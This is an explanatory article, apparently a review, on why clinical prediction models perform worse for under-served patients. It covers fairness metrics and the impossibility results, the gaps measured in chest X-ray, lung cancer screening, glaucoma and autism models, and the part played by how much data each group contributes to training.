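# Bias in clinical prediction models: why they perform worse for under-served patients, and what reduces the gap

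## How clinical prediction models are scored, and what a gap between groups means

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses what a hospital knows about a patient to estimate the probability that they have a disease or will develop one. Some models are short equations based on age, sex and a few test results. Others are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers, that work directly on a chest X-ray or a heart tracing. Doctors use the estimates to help decide who gets a scan first, who should see a specialist and who can go home. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) cites an estimate that 65% of US hospitals were using such tools in 2023.

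Many clinical prediction models work less well for some groups of patients than for others, often groups that medicine has served badly before, such as women, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on low incomes. This is usually called bias. Researchers disagree about its causes and remedies, and some of the disagreement begins with how to measure it. A model has several error rates, and two of them can rank the same groups in opposite orders. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that one error measure favoured men over women, while another did the reverse for the same models.

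### From patient records to a yes or no

A developer builds a model from the records of past patients. Each record supplies inputs, such as laboratory values or the brightness of every pixel in an image, and a label, which is the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. The training program starts with a poor formula, compares its outputs with the labels, adjusts the formula to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average error over all patients and ignores which group each patient belongs to.

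Labels can be wrong. In the large public X-ray collections, software produced most labels by scanning the text of radiologists' reports, so a positive pneumonia label means that the software classified the report as describing pneumonia.

The finished model outputs a score, usually a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off at which that score counts as a yes. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend the more extensive operation for patients whose estimated probability is 10% or higher. This cut-off reflects a judgement that up to nine unnecessary extensive operations are acceptable for each one that removes a cancer. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable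 cut-off anywhere between 5% and 40%. Van Calster and colleagues insist that the choice should rest on this kind of medical judgement, never on a search for the value that optimises a statistic.

### One table and the measures that come out of it

When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women with the 10% cut-off, the results fell into four boxes.

| | Malignant tumour (434) | Benign tumour (460) |
|---|---|---|
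| Model output: high risk (578) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives |
| Model output: low risk (316) | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives |

The error rates are calculated from the columns. The model flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer, a sensitivity of 95%, and missed 20, a false-negative rate of 5%. It cleared 296 of the 460 women without cancer, a specificity of 64%, and wrongly flagged the other 164, a false-positive rate of 36%.

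The top row shows that the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer, so its positive predictive value is 72%. Doctors and patients want this number when they have the model's output but don't yet know the diagnosis. It depends on prevalence, the share of the group that has the disease. Nearly half of these women had cancer. In a clinic where cancer was rarer, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a lower positive predictive value.

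All these figures depend on the cut-off. Lowering it catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that the model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91. But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, while even women at extreme risk would fall below the cut-off.

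Calibration measures this. A model is calibrated if, among patients given a 20% risk, 20% turn out to have the disease, and likewise for every other risk. ADNEX did less well on calibration. The 894 women had 23% more cancers than its probabilities added up to.

Comparing the AUC within each group can also miss bias in how a model ranks patients from different groups. If a model halved every Black patient's score, the AUC would stay the same among Black patients and among white patients, but Black patients would move down any waiting list the two groups shared. *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes also measuring how often a model ranks a patient from one group who falls ill sooner above a patient from another group who falls ill later.

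### Why "no finding" turns the terms around

Chest X-ray models usually produce a score for each of a dozen or so diseases and one for "no finding", which means that none of those diseases is present. A "positive" for "no finding" is a healthy patient, so the error rates have the reverse of their usual meaning. A false positive is an ill patient whom the model calls healthy, whereas in the ovarian table it is a woman who gets a bigger operation than she needed.

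The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients whom the model calls healthy, and the overdiagnosis rate is the share of healthy patients whom it calls ill. In chest X-ray studies, these equal the false-positive and false-negative rates of the "no finding" label, respectively. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues treat underdiagnosis as the more serious error. A patient with the wrong diagnosis still sees a clinician who may notice the mistake, but a patient whom a triage system marks as healthy may wait a long time to see anyone.

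### Five definitions of fairness

Each common fairness criterion requires one quantity to be equal across groups. For a model that flags illness, the criteria are as follows.

| Criterion | What has to be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of all patients flagged |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity |
| Equalised odds | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value |
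| Calibration within groups | The meaning of a score: a 20% risk is a 20% risk in every group |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity largely because they considered demographic parity a bad criterion. Their first objection was that a model can satisfy demographic parity by selecting people accurately in one group and inaccurately in the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. Their second objection, which matters more in medicine, was that if a disease is more common in one group, a model that made no mistakes would fail demographic parity.

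Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, illustrate the criteria with an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Equal opportunity requires the alarm to catch the same share of sepsis cases among Black patients as among white patients. Equalised odds also requires false alarms to be equally frequent among Black and white patients who do not develop sepsis, so it is stricter. The review defines both criteria correctly, but its prose wrongly describes equal opportunity as the stricter one.

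Hardt and colleagues defined equal opportunity for cases where the positive outcome is the one people want, such as getting a loan. Applied literally to a "no finding" label, it would require the model to correctly clear the same share of healthy patients in each group, but it would not limit the gap in missed illness. Readers of chest X-ray papers therefore need to check which error the term refers to.

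Clinical researchers use some of these criteria much more than others. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness*, a 2024 review, counted 184 uses of performance measures such as accuracy and error rates to compare groups, but only nine studies that looked at calibration.

### Why the criteria conflict

A model might have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. The disease affects 30% of the first group and 10% of the second.

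| | 30% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 300 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 270 | 90 |
| Healthy but flagged | 70 | 90 |
| Positive predictive value | 270 of 340 = 79% | 90 of 180 = 50% |
| Ill among those cleared | 30 of 660 = 4.5% | 10 of 820 = 1.2% |

Equalised odds holds exactly, but predictive parity fails badly. A flagged patient has an 80% chance of being ill in the first group and a 50% chance in the second. The last row shows the opposite pattern. An all-clear is more reliable in the second group, because where few patients are ill, few of those the model clears can be ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues explain the reversal in their X-ray results the same way.

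One could try to repair the second group's 50%. Higher sensitivity will not do it, because even a model that caught all 100 ill patients would reach only 100 out of 190, or 53%. The false alarms have to fall from 90 to about 23, and then the false-positive rate is 2.6% in one group and 10% in the other, so equalised odds is gone. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relationship into one equation, in which p is the prevalence, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false-positive and false-negative rates:

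FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Fix the PPV and the FNR, and the prevalence alone settles the FPR.

Her example was COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica journalists had shown that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. Because recorded reoffending was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, no imperfect score of this kind could have treated the groups equally on both measures.

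*Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the exact conditions for this result, which people often quote loosely. If two groups differ in prevalence, and a yes-or-no model detects at least some ill patients and raises at least some false alarms, then sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value cannot all be equal across the groups. All three can be equal if the groups have the same prevalence. They can also be equal if the model never raises a false alarm, because its positive predictive value is then 100% in both groups.

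Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that applies to the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cut-off. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for ill patients in both groups, and the same average score for healthy patients in both groups. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal prevalence or prediction is perfect. They can all hold approximately only if one of those two cases approximately holds.

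*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof that when two groups have different rates of illness, a calibrated model that gives ill patients the same average risk in both groups must give healthy patients different average risks, unless it gives every ill patient a risk of 100%. This is because a calibrated model's predicted risks for a group add up to the number of ill people in it. For example, suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, with 300 ill in the first and 100 in the second, and the model gives ill patients an average risk of 70% in both. In the first group, the ill patients account for 210 of the total of 300, which leaves 90 to spread over 700 healthy people, an average of about 13%. In the second, they account for 70 of the total of 100, which leaves 30 to spread over 900 healthy people, an average of about 3%.

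The theorems still allow a calibrated model to have one error rate that is equal across groups, such as the false-negative rate. Pleiss and colleagues showed that when nobody can improve the model for the worse-off group, the developer can achieve this only by withholding real predictions from randomly chosen patients in the other group and giving them the group average instead. They expected most practitioners to object, and in a hospital probably everyone would. This is an example of levelling down, which narrows a gap by making the model worse for one group without helping the other.

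A second way to have both calibration and equal error rates is to require calibration of the score and equal error rates of the decisions based on it. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a method for building calibrated scores that lead a rational user who ignores group membership to decisions with equal error rates. Those decisions will generally be less accurate overall than the best available ones.

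### Who counts as under-served

An under-served group is one whose members have historically received less or worse care, for reasons such as race, sex, income or insurance. Such a group can be large. Women account for 48% of the images in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, and they count as under-served because doctors have tended to underdiagnose them. Seyyed-Kalantari's team also counts younger patients as under-served, though age fits the definition less well.

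In these data, race is a category the patient chose from a short list. Race and ethnicity are partly social constructs with unclear boundaries, and the category a person picks can vary with age, social position and how far they have adapted to the surrounding society, so two people with the same ancestry may end up in different groups. Race is also often missing. MIMIC-CXR has race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, which leaves roughly 100,000 X-rays without either, so a racial comparison in this dataset covers only its sicker patients.

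Researchers who use MIMIC-CXR rely on insurance type as a proxy for income. Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes, covers 9% of the images with a recorded insurer. Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, accounts for another 46%, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it is so closely tied to age. The remaining 45% are labelled "other", which includes both low-paid and well-paid workers with employer plans. Insurance also directly affects the quality of care, so a gap between Medicaid patients and the rest may reflect how hospitals treat people on Medicaid as much as how poor they are.

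Neher and Wolfson warn that checking only the familiar categories can miss groups nobody thought to name in advance, such as girls under 18 or patients with an earlier cancer.

### A gap, an unfair gap and a harm

A performance gap is a difference between groups in a stated error rate or accuracy measure. A gap can arise even when a model makes the best possible use of the available information. In a group where a disease is rarer, a smaller share of the patients who have it tend to be above a common risk cut-off, so sensitivity is lower even if every predicted probability is correct. The way researchers measure performance can also create a gap. If doctors give an effective treatment to patients the model rates as high-risk, fewer of them fall ill, and the model appears to have overestimated their risk.

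Statistics alone cannot settle whether a gap is unfair. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Some critics ask why anyone should equalise error rates if doing so makes the model worse for some patients than it could be. *Classification* replies that error rates show who is harmed by the model's mistakes, and that publishing them gives developers a reason to collect better data. Seyyed-Kalantari's team argues that even if lower prevalence fully explains why a model misses more illness in Black patients, those patients are still at a disadvantage. That seems right from the patients' point of view, but developers also need to know what causes the gap, because the remedy depends on it.

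Harm depends on what people do with the output. Suppose a model misses more illness in Medicaid patients. The gap may hurt nobody if a radiologist reads every film within the hour anyway, but it delays those patients' treatment if the model sets the order of the queue. Harm can also occur with no visible gap, and even with excellent accuracy, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed with what they call harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if a model predicts a poor outcome for a certain kind of patient, doctors may withhold treatment, and the patients then do badly. Because the prediction came true, the model still looks accurate and well calibrated after deployment.

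According to *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, a trade-press summary of a 2026 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, most fairness measures in use depend on a model's accuracy or on a cut-off, and few assess whether using the model leads to better decisions.

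## The gaps that have been measured

Much of the evidence on performance gaps comes from three public collections of American chest X-rays.

| Collection | Hospital | Years | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 2011–2016 | 371,858 | 65,079 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 223,648 | 64,740 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, Maryland | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 |

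The NIH Clinical Center is a research hospital that admits only people with an illness the institutes are studying. Its collection has only front views of the chest, and its list of diseases overlaps only partly with those of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. All three collections record age and sex. MIMIC-CXR also records race and insurance for many patients, and Stanford later released race data for CheXpert.

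### The 2021 underdiagnosis study

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on each collection separately and then on all 707,626 images together. They used DenseNet-121, a 121-layer image-recognition network already trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. For each of the four datasets, they trained five copies that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, and averaged the results. The models received only the image, never the patient's age, sex or race. The team applied the same cut-off to every patient, chosen to maximise the F1 score, which balances the share of true cases a model finds against the share of its positive calls that are right. The models were about as accurate as any at the time, with average AUCs between 0.81 and 0.86.

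In MIMIC-CXR, the models wrongly labelled ill patients as healthy more often when the patients were female, under 20, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid. This underdiagnosis was often even more common among patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. However, the smallest combined groups did not always have the highest rates.

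The groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis. If the models had just been noisier on Black patients' X-rays, both errors should have gone up. Instead, the models erred towards "healthy", which the team took as a sign that they were amplifying a bias already present in medical care. The pattern may have a more mundane explanation, because one error rises and the other falls whenever one group's scores are lower overall and the same cut-off is used for everyone. Critics have also argued that differences between groups in how common disease is complicate the comparison.

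The patients whom the models missed were also more likely than ill patients in general to have lung lesions, and less likely to have pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

Results were similar in CheXpert and the combined dataset, where women and younger patients had the highest underdiagnosis rates. In the NIH data, however, men had a higher rate than women, and patients over 80 had the highest rate of any age group. The age result is weak evidence because patients over 80 account for 1% of the NIH images, and only 37 of their images in the test set were labelled "no finding". Among women in the NIH data, those under 20 were again the most underdiagnosed.

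### The same models, disease by disease

A year earlier, *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) had used nearly the same models to measure the gap in sensitivity between the best-served and worst-served groups for each disease. The table gives the average gap across diseases, in percentage points.

| Groups compared | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
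| Sex | 7 | 6 | 19 | 5 |
| Age | 25 | 27 | 41 | 22 |
| Race | 23 | – | – | – |
| Insurance | 10 | – | – | – |

In MIMIC-CXR, models performed worse for women than for men on 10 of 13 labels. They also performed worse for Medicaid patients on 10 labels and for Hispanic patients on 9. The widest racial gap was 44 points, for pneumonia. In CheXpert, models performed worse for women on 7 of 13 labels, a nearly even split.

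Chance can inflate the age gaps more than the sex gaps, because the team compared five age bands but only two sexes. The difference between the best and worst of five uncertain estimates will usually be larger than the difference between two, even if the model performs equally well for every group. In the NIH data, the age gap for emphysema was 100 points, meaning that the model caught every case in one band and none in another. A gap that large nearly always comes from a band with only a handful of cases.

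Training on all three collections combined gave the smallest sex and age gaps, and the team suggested that pooling data from different hospitals might reduce bias. That may be right, but the combined dataset included only the eight labels that all three collections share, so its averages cover a different set of conditions from those of the individual collections.

### Foundation models

Since then, many developers have switched to foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge numbers of images for general use. A hospital or company can adapt one to its own task with little extra data. Training on images from more patients might narrow the gaps.

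In an early test, classifiers built on a chest X-ray foundation model had larger gaps between groups than an ordinary neural network and were less accurate overall. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, studied a proprietary model trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. They trained three small classifiers on its output and compared them with a DenseNet-121, using the same CheXpert images for both. They scored each by its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, and resampled the test patients so that the groups matched in age and in how common each disease was. The three foundation-model classifiers scored 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than their average across groups on "no finding", and 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients on pleural effusion. "Dataset size alone does not guarantee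 a better or fairer model," Glocker said in the Radiological Society of North America's press release, *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023).

CheXzero, a different kind of foundation model, learned by matching MIMIC-CXR images to the radiologists' written reports, without disease labels. The user supplies two sentences, such as "the patient has pneumonia" and "the patient does not have pneumonia", and the model computes which fits the image better. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the three American collections and two others, PadChest from Spain and VinDr-CXR from Vietnam.

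In MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero also wrongly labelled ill patients as healthy more often if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40. This underdiagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher in women aged 18 to 40 than in women over 80. The groups with more underdiagnosis again had less overdiagnosis.

Yang and colleagues also compared the model with radiologists, which earlier studies had not done. Three board-certified radiologists had read the 666 images of the CheXpert test set. On three findings (pleural effusion, lung opacity and a widened outline of the heart and central chest), CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But the radiologists had smaller gaps on all three findings between the sexes, between the youngest and oldest adults, between Black and white patients, and between Black women and white men. A comparison on the Vietnamese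 images also suggested that radiologists had smaller gaps.

The radiologists did not show the same gaps, at least not to the same degree. It is hard to say how far this generalises, because there were only three readers and the 666 images include few Black women with any one finding. The paper reports P values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, smaller than a test on 666 images could produce. They appear to come from comparing repeated resamples of the same images, and a researcher can draw as many resamples as they like. The reference answers also came from radiologists, so a mistake that the whole profession makes would not show up as a gap.

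On the Spanish images, the team looked at 48 findings that CheXzero could detect reasonably well. The gap in missed cases between men and women exceeded 5 points for 31 of them, and the gap between adults under 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45. The most extreme gaps are again suspicious because they involve findings that appeared in few images. The widest sex gap, 24 points, was for multiple nodules (102 images), and an age gap of 100 points was for breathing tubes in the neck (163 images).

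Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with an almost equally accurate DenseNet trained conventionally on disease labels. CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR, but the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps on the other four collections. Together with Glocker's results, this gives no reason to think that foundation models are generally fairer or less fair than earlier models.

### Rare findings

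Averages over common diseases can hide how a model performs for patients with uncommon ones. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked only at the rarest labels in two chest X-ray collections: 5 of 15 in VinDr-CXR, from Vietnam, and 13 of 40 in an expanded version of MIMIC-CXR, from Boston. With standard training and cut-offs that maximised F1, their model missed 67% of rare findings in the Vietnamese data and 86% in the Boston data.

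In the Boston data, the model missed even more rare findings in some groups: 91 of 100 in the worse-affected sex, 95 in the worst-affected age group, 96 in the worst-affected racial group and about 90 in the worst-affected insurance group. But it missed nearly nine in ten across all patients, so the gap between groups is not the main problem.

In the Vietnamese data, the model missed 82% of cases in the worst-off age group, with an uncertainty range of 50% to 100%. The test set contained 56 rare findings, between 3 and 19 for each disease. About half the images lacked usable information on sex, and 69% lacked the patient's age. Which sex fared worse also changed when the team used a different training method.

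The cut-off mattered a great deal. Pham and colleagues kept one trained model's scores unchanged but replaced the F1 cut-offs for rare diseases with ones that caught as many cases as possible in the worst-off group. They required only that at least 5% of positive predictions be correct, which allows up to 19 false alarms for each correct prediction.

| | Rare findings missed, per 100 | Rare findings flagged, per 100 X-rays |
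|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR, F1 cut-offs | 47 | 5 |
| VinDr-CXR, new cut-offs | 27 | 39 |
| MIMIC-CXR, F1 cut-offs | 87 | 6 |
| MIMIC-CXR, new cut-offs | 74 | 19 |

Few radiology departments could check 39 rare-disease alerts for every 100 X-rays. Pham and colleagues present the exercise as a way to measure the problem and do not claim to have fixed it.

### Lung cancer screening

Chest X-ray studies mostly compare the same few groups in the same few hospitals. A test on CT scans found worse performance for a less familiar set of groups. Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, used 5,911 scans from a large American trial that screened heavy smokers aged 55 to 74. Of these scans, 581 were from people with lung cancer.

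They tested three models. Sybil, a neural network, analyses the whole scan. Venkadesh21, also a neural network, analyses only a small block around each nodule, a spot in the lung that may be cancer. PanCan2b, which British guidelines recommend, is a short formula that combines the nodule's size and appearance with the patient's age, sex and other risk factors.

| Model | Group that did worse | Result | Did a clinical factor explain it? |
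|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil | Men | AUC 0.81, against 0.88 for women | No |
| Venkadesh21 | Black participants | Caught 39% of cancers, against 69% for white participants | No |
| PanCan2b | People with a body mass index under 25 | AUC 0.73, against 0.81 | No |
| Sybil | People with a body mass index under 25 | Cleared 46% of healthy scans, against 53% | Possibly: emphysema |
| Sybil | People who had not finished high school | Cleared 36% of healthy scans, against 51% | No |
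| Venkadesh21 | People who had not finished high school | Cleared 55% of healthy scans, against 67% | No |
| PanCan2b | People who had not finished high school | Cleared 36% of healthy scans, against 45% | Yes: age and nodule size |

The figure for cancers caught uses a cut-off at which the model clears 90% of all healthy scans, while the figures for healthy scans cleared use a cut-off at which it catches 90% of all cancers.

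To look for explanations, the team listed the ten clinical factors that differed most between the two groups, such as smoking history or earlier illnesses. They split the scans by each factor and ruled the factor out if the gap persisted in either half. This test can easily leave a gap "unexplained" when several factors each account for part of it. Following an ethical framework named JustEFAB, the team calls the unexplained gaps unfair, but it would be safer to call them "not yet explained".

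Sybil's sex gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant when Gaur and colleagues compared men and women of similar height. They did not accept height as an explanation because it has no strong link to lung cancer, but height could still affect the scan images that the network analyses. Earlier tests of Sybil, on other scans from the same trial and at two American hospitals, had found no difference in AUC between the sexes.

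The racial gap in Venkadesh21 is the most alarming number in the table and also the least certain. The data contained 28 cancer scans from Black participants, and the model caught 11 of them (39%) at the stricter cut-off. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, but even the top of that range is below the figure for white participants, so a hospital using this cut-off would have good reason to worry. At the lower cut-off, which catches 90% of all cancers, the model caught 82% among Black participants and 90% among white participants, a difference well within the margin of error.

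### Glaucoma and autism

The direction of a racial gap can differ between diseases. Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model*, trained a DenseNet to detect the most common form of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, in 37,399 eye photographs from 1,636 people. Like the chest X-ray models, it missed a larger share of cases among women and among people under 60. But its miss rate was 2.5 percentage points higher among non-Black patients than among Black patients, and it wrongly diagnosed glaucoma most often in Black patients aged 60 or over. Glaucoma was rarer in each group with a higher miss rate. For example, it appeared in 4.8% of women's photographs and 8.1% of men's.

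Gaps also appear in models that don't use images. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* (Kaat, Campagna and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that combines questionnaires from caregivers and therapists with an interview and an observation over video. The study included 639 toddlers in Illinois who were already receiving help for delayed development, 80% of whom turned out to be autistic. Among the 213 children set aside for testing, the model correctly identified 90% of those who were autistic and 84% of those who were not.

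The model failed most of the team's fairness checks. Under equalised odds, for example, there was a gap of 25 points between boys and girls and 10 points between Black and white children. Almost all of this came from false alarms, which were rare and occurred mainly among boys, white children and children without cognitive delays. There were none among girls and one among Black children. Because the test group included only 41 children who were not autistic, one or two mistakes can change these figures substantially.

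Kaat and colleagues suggest that the model may be underdiagnosing minoritised children. Their numbers only partly support this, because few false alarms do not imply many missed cases, and the model missed more autistic boys than girls. The interview and the observation, when scored in the usual way, failed many of the same checks, although their errors were mostly towards overdiagnosis. The team concluded that the model had inherited its biases from these two assessments.

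### Which gaps are larger than chance

Small groups often make these comparisons unreliable. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) built 117 chest X-ray models, one for each pairing of nine published image networks with 13 findings. To account for small groups, they estimated how large each gap could be by chance if the groups were equal, repeatedly drawing patients at random and keeping each patient's images together. Ten X-rays of one person carry less information than X-rays of ten people, so treating them as separate makes chance gaps look smaller than they are.

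In MIMIC-CXR, the typical racial gap in AUC was 0.060, but chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.046. The racial gap in AUC was not statistically significant in any of the 117 models, in either MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert. The racial gap in the false-positive rate was significant in 107 models in MIMIC-CXR, where it was typically 12 percentage points, and in 54 models in CheXpert, where it was typically 6. So within one hospital, the models seem to rank ill patients above healthy ones about equally well in each racial group, but a shared cut-off gives the groups different false-positive rates. The finding about ranking is uncertain because, in MIMIC-CXR, the test would usually have missed an AUC gap smaller than about 0.08.

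Combining data from different hospitals exaggerates racial gaps. When all the data were pooled, the typical gap in false-alarm rates rose to 21 percentage points. One model for collapsed lung raised false alarms on 34% of Asian patients' X-rays and 11% of Hispanic patients' X-rays. But every Hispanic patient in the test came from Boston and most of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so much of that gap may be a difference between the two hospitals.

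Age gaps persisted more than the others within hospitals, where they were significant in AUC for 64 of the 117 models and in false alarms for 116. The large age gaps in the older studies therefore didn't arise only from comparing more groups. Age also explains some of the other gaps. Differences in AUC between insurance groups were significant in 59 models, but in none once Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age. The same study also tested models for skin cancer and glaucoma, and their false-alarm rates typically varied with age by 32 points on skin images and 42 on eye images.

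Sex gaps are less consistent. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, measured underdiagnosis in classifiers built on two recent foundation models. On CheXpert, the underdiagnosis rate was 14 to 17 points higher for under-40s than for the largest age group, and about 10 points higher for Black patients than for white patients, but men and women hardly differed. On the NIH images, the rate was 1 to 4 points higher for women than for men, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari's team had found a higher rate for men there in 2021. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant sex difference in false alarms in any of the models they tested on the NIH images. The 2021 result may therefore have been specific to the models tested then, or noise. Askari and Golnari thought the two collections too different to average together.

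Some models show only small gaps. *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) describes a system that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, and reports how well its ratings agreed with reference ratings, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.93 for men and 0.94 for women, and 0.94 for white patients and 0.95 for Black patients. It was lowest for Hispanic patients, at 0.87, and among age groups it was lowest for 18-to-40-year-olds, at 0.91. Agreement scores do not distinguish overrating urgency from underrating it, so they cannot rule out an underdiagnosis gap. The Hispanic result is based on 262 cases, and Hispanic patients did marginally better than white patients on the paper's other measure, an average of F1 scores.

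## First explanation: too few patients from the group in the training data

A model learns what pneumonia looks like in women mostly from X-rays of women with pneumonia. If the training data include few of them, the model must rely on what it learned from men, whose chests look different, and it makes more mistakes. If small samples explain the gaps, the gaps should shrink as the group's sample grows. Many under-served groups have small samples. Among the MIMIC-CXR images with recorded race, 19% come from Black patients, 6% from Hispanic patients, 3% from Asian patients and 0.3% from Native American patients.

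### Changing the mix of men and women

The best evidence comes from an experiment by Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), reported in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained a DenseNet-121 on sets of NIH chest X-rays in which women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. They kept the number of cases of each disease the same for men and women, so that only the sex mix changed. They repeated the experiment with 20 random selections of images, then with two other networks and with the CheXpert dataset.

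Models trained only on images of men had a lower AUC for women than models trained only on images of women, and the reverse held for men. Even when the minority sex made up 25% of the images, its average AUC was significantly lower than with a balanced set. But for either sex, AUC was not measurably lower with a balanced set than with a set made up entirely of that sex, so it dropped only when that sex's share of the images fell below some minimum.

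Comparisons between existing collections also suggest that models perform worse on groups with fewer patients in the training data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models did worst on patients under 40 in all three collections with age data. The F1 score for these patients was 0.34 in the collection where they made up 6% of the patients, 0.44 where they made up 19% and 0.62 where they made up 32%. This is weaker evidence than Larrazabal's, because the collections differ in many other ways and F1 tends to be lower where disease is rarer, as it usually is in younger patients.

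### The part of the error that more data can remove

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error into three parts:

- **Variance** is the error that comes from having trained on one particular sample of patients. It shrinks as the sample grows.
- **Bias**, in a narrow statistical sense, is the error of a model too simple for the group's pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a risk that rises and then falls.
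- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the inputs don't contain the answer. A tumour hidden behind the heart may leave no trace on an X-ray.

Bias and noise together set a floor under the error. Chen and colleagues describe the error curve as αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of patients from the group, δ is the floor, and α and β set how high the curve starts and how fast it falls. For example, if α is 2 and β is 1/2, the error is the floor plus 2/√n.

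| Group | Floor | Error now | With four times as many patients | With unlimited patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 patients | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
| 2,500 patients | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 40,000 patients, higher floor | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.135 | 0.13 |

The last two groups have the same error, so a single test can't distinguish them. Increasing the smaller group from 2,500 patients to 40,000 would lower its error to 0.11, matching the first group. The group with the higher floor already has 40,000 patients, and adding more would never lower its error to 0.11.

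A developer can often tell whether more patients from the group would help by training on a tenth of the data, then a fifth, and so on, and checking whether the group's error is still falling. If it has stopped falling, the remedy is a more flexible model or a new kind of measurement, such as another blood test or a different scan. Chen and colleagues proved that when noise differs between groups, a model without new information can equalise their errors only by doing worse than it could for at least one group.

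One study tested whether more training data narrows the gaps between groups, using a simple model to predict in-hospital deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only 3% of the sample and white patients made up 71%. Error fell in every group as the training set grew, but only some of the differences between groups narrowed. In a second test, which predicted income from census records, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut the gap in false-negative rates between men and women by 40%. According to the fitted curves, a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data.

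This account still treats each group as if it learned alone. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, added a term for the total amount of data from everyone:

error = σ²/(group's sample)^p + τ²/(total sample)^q + floor

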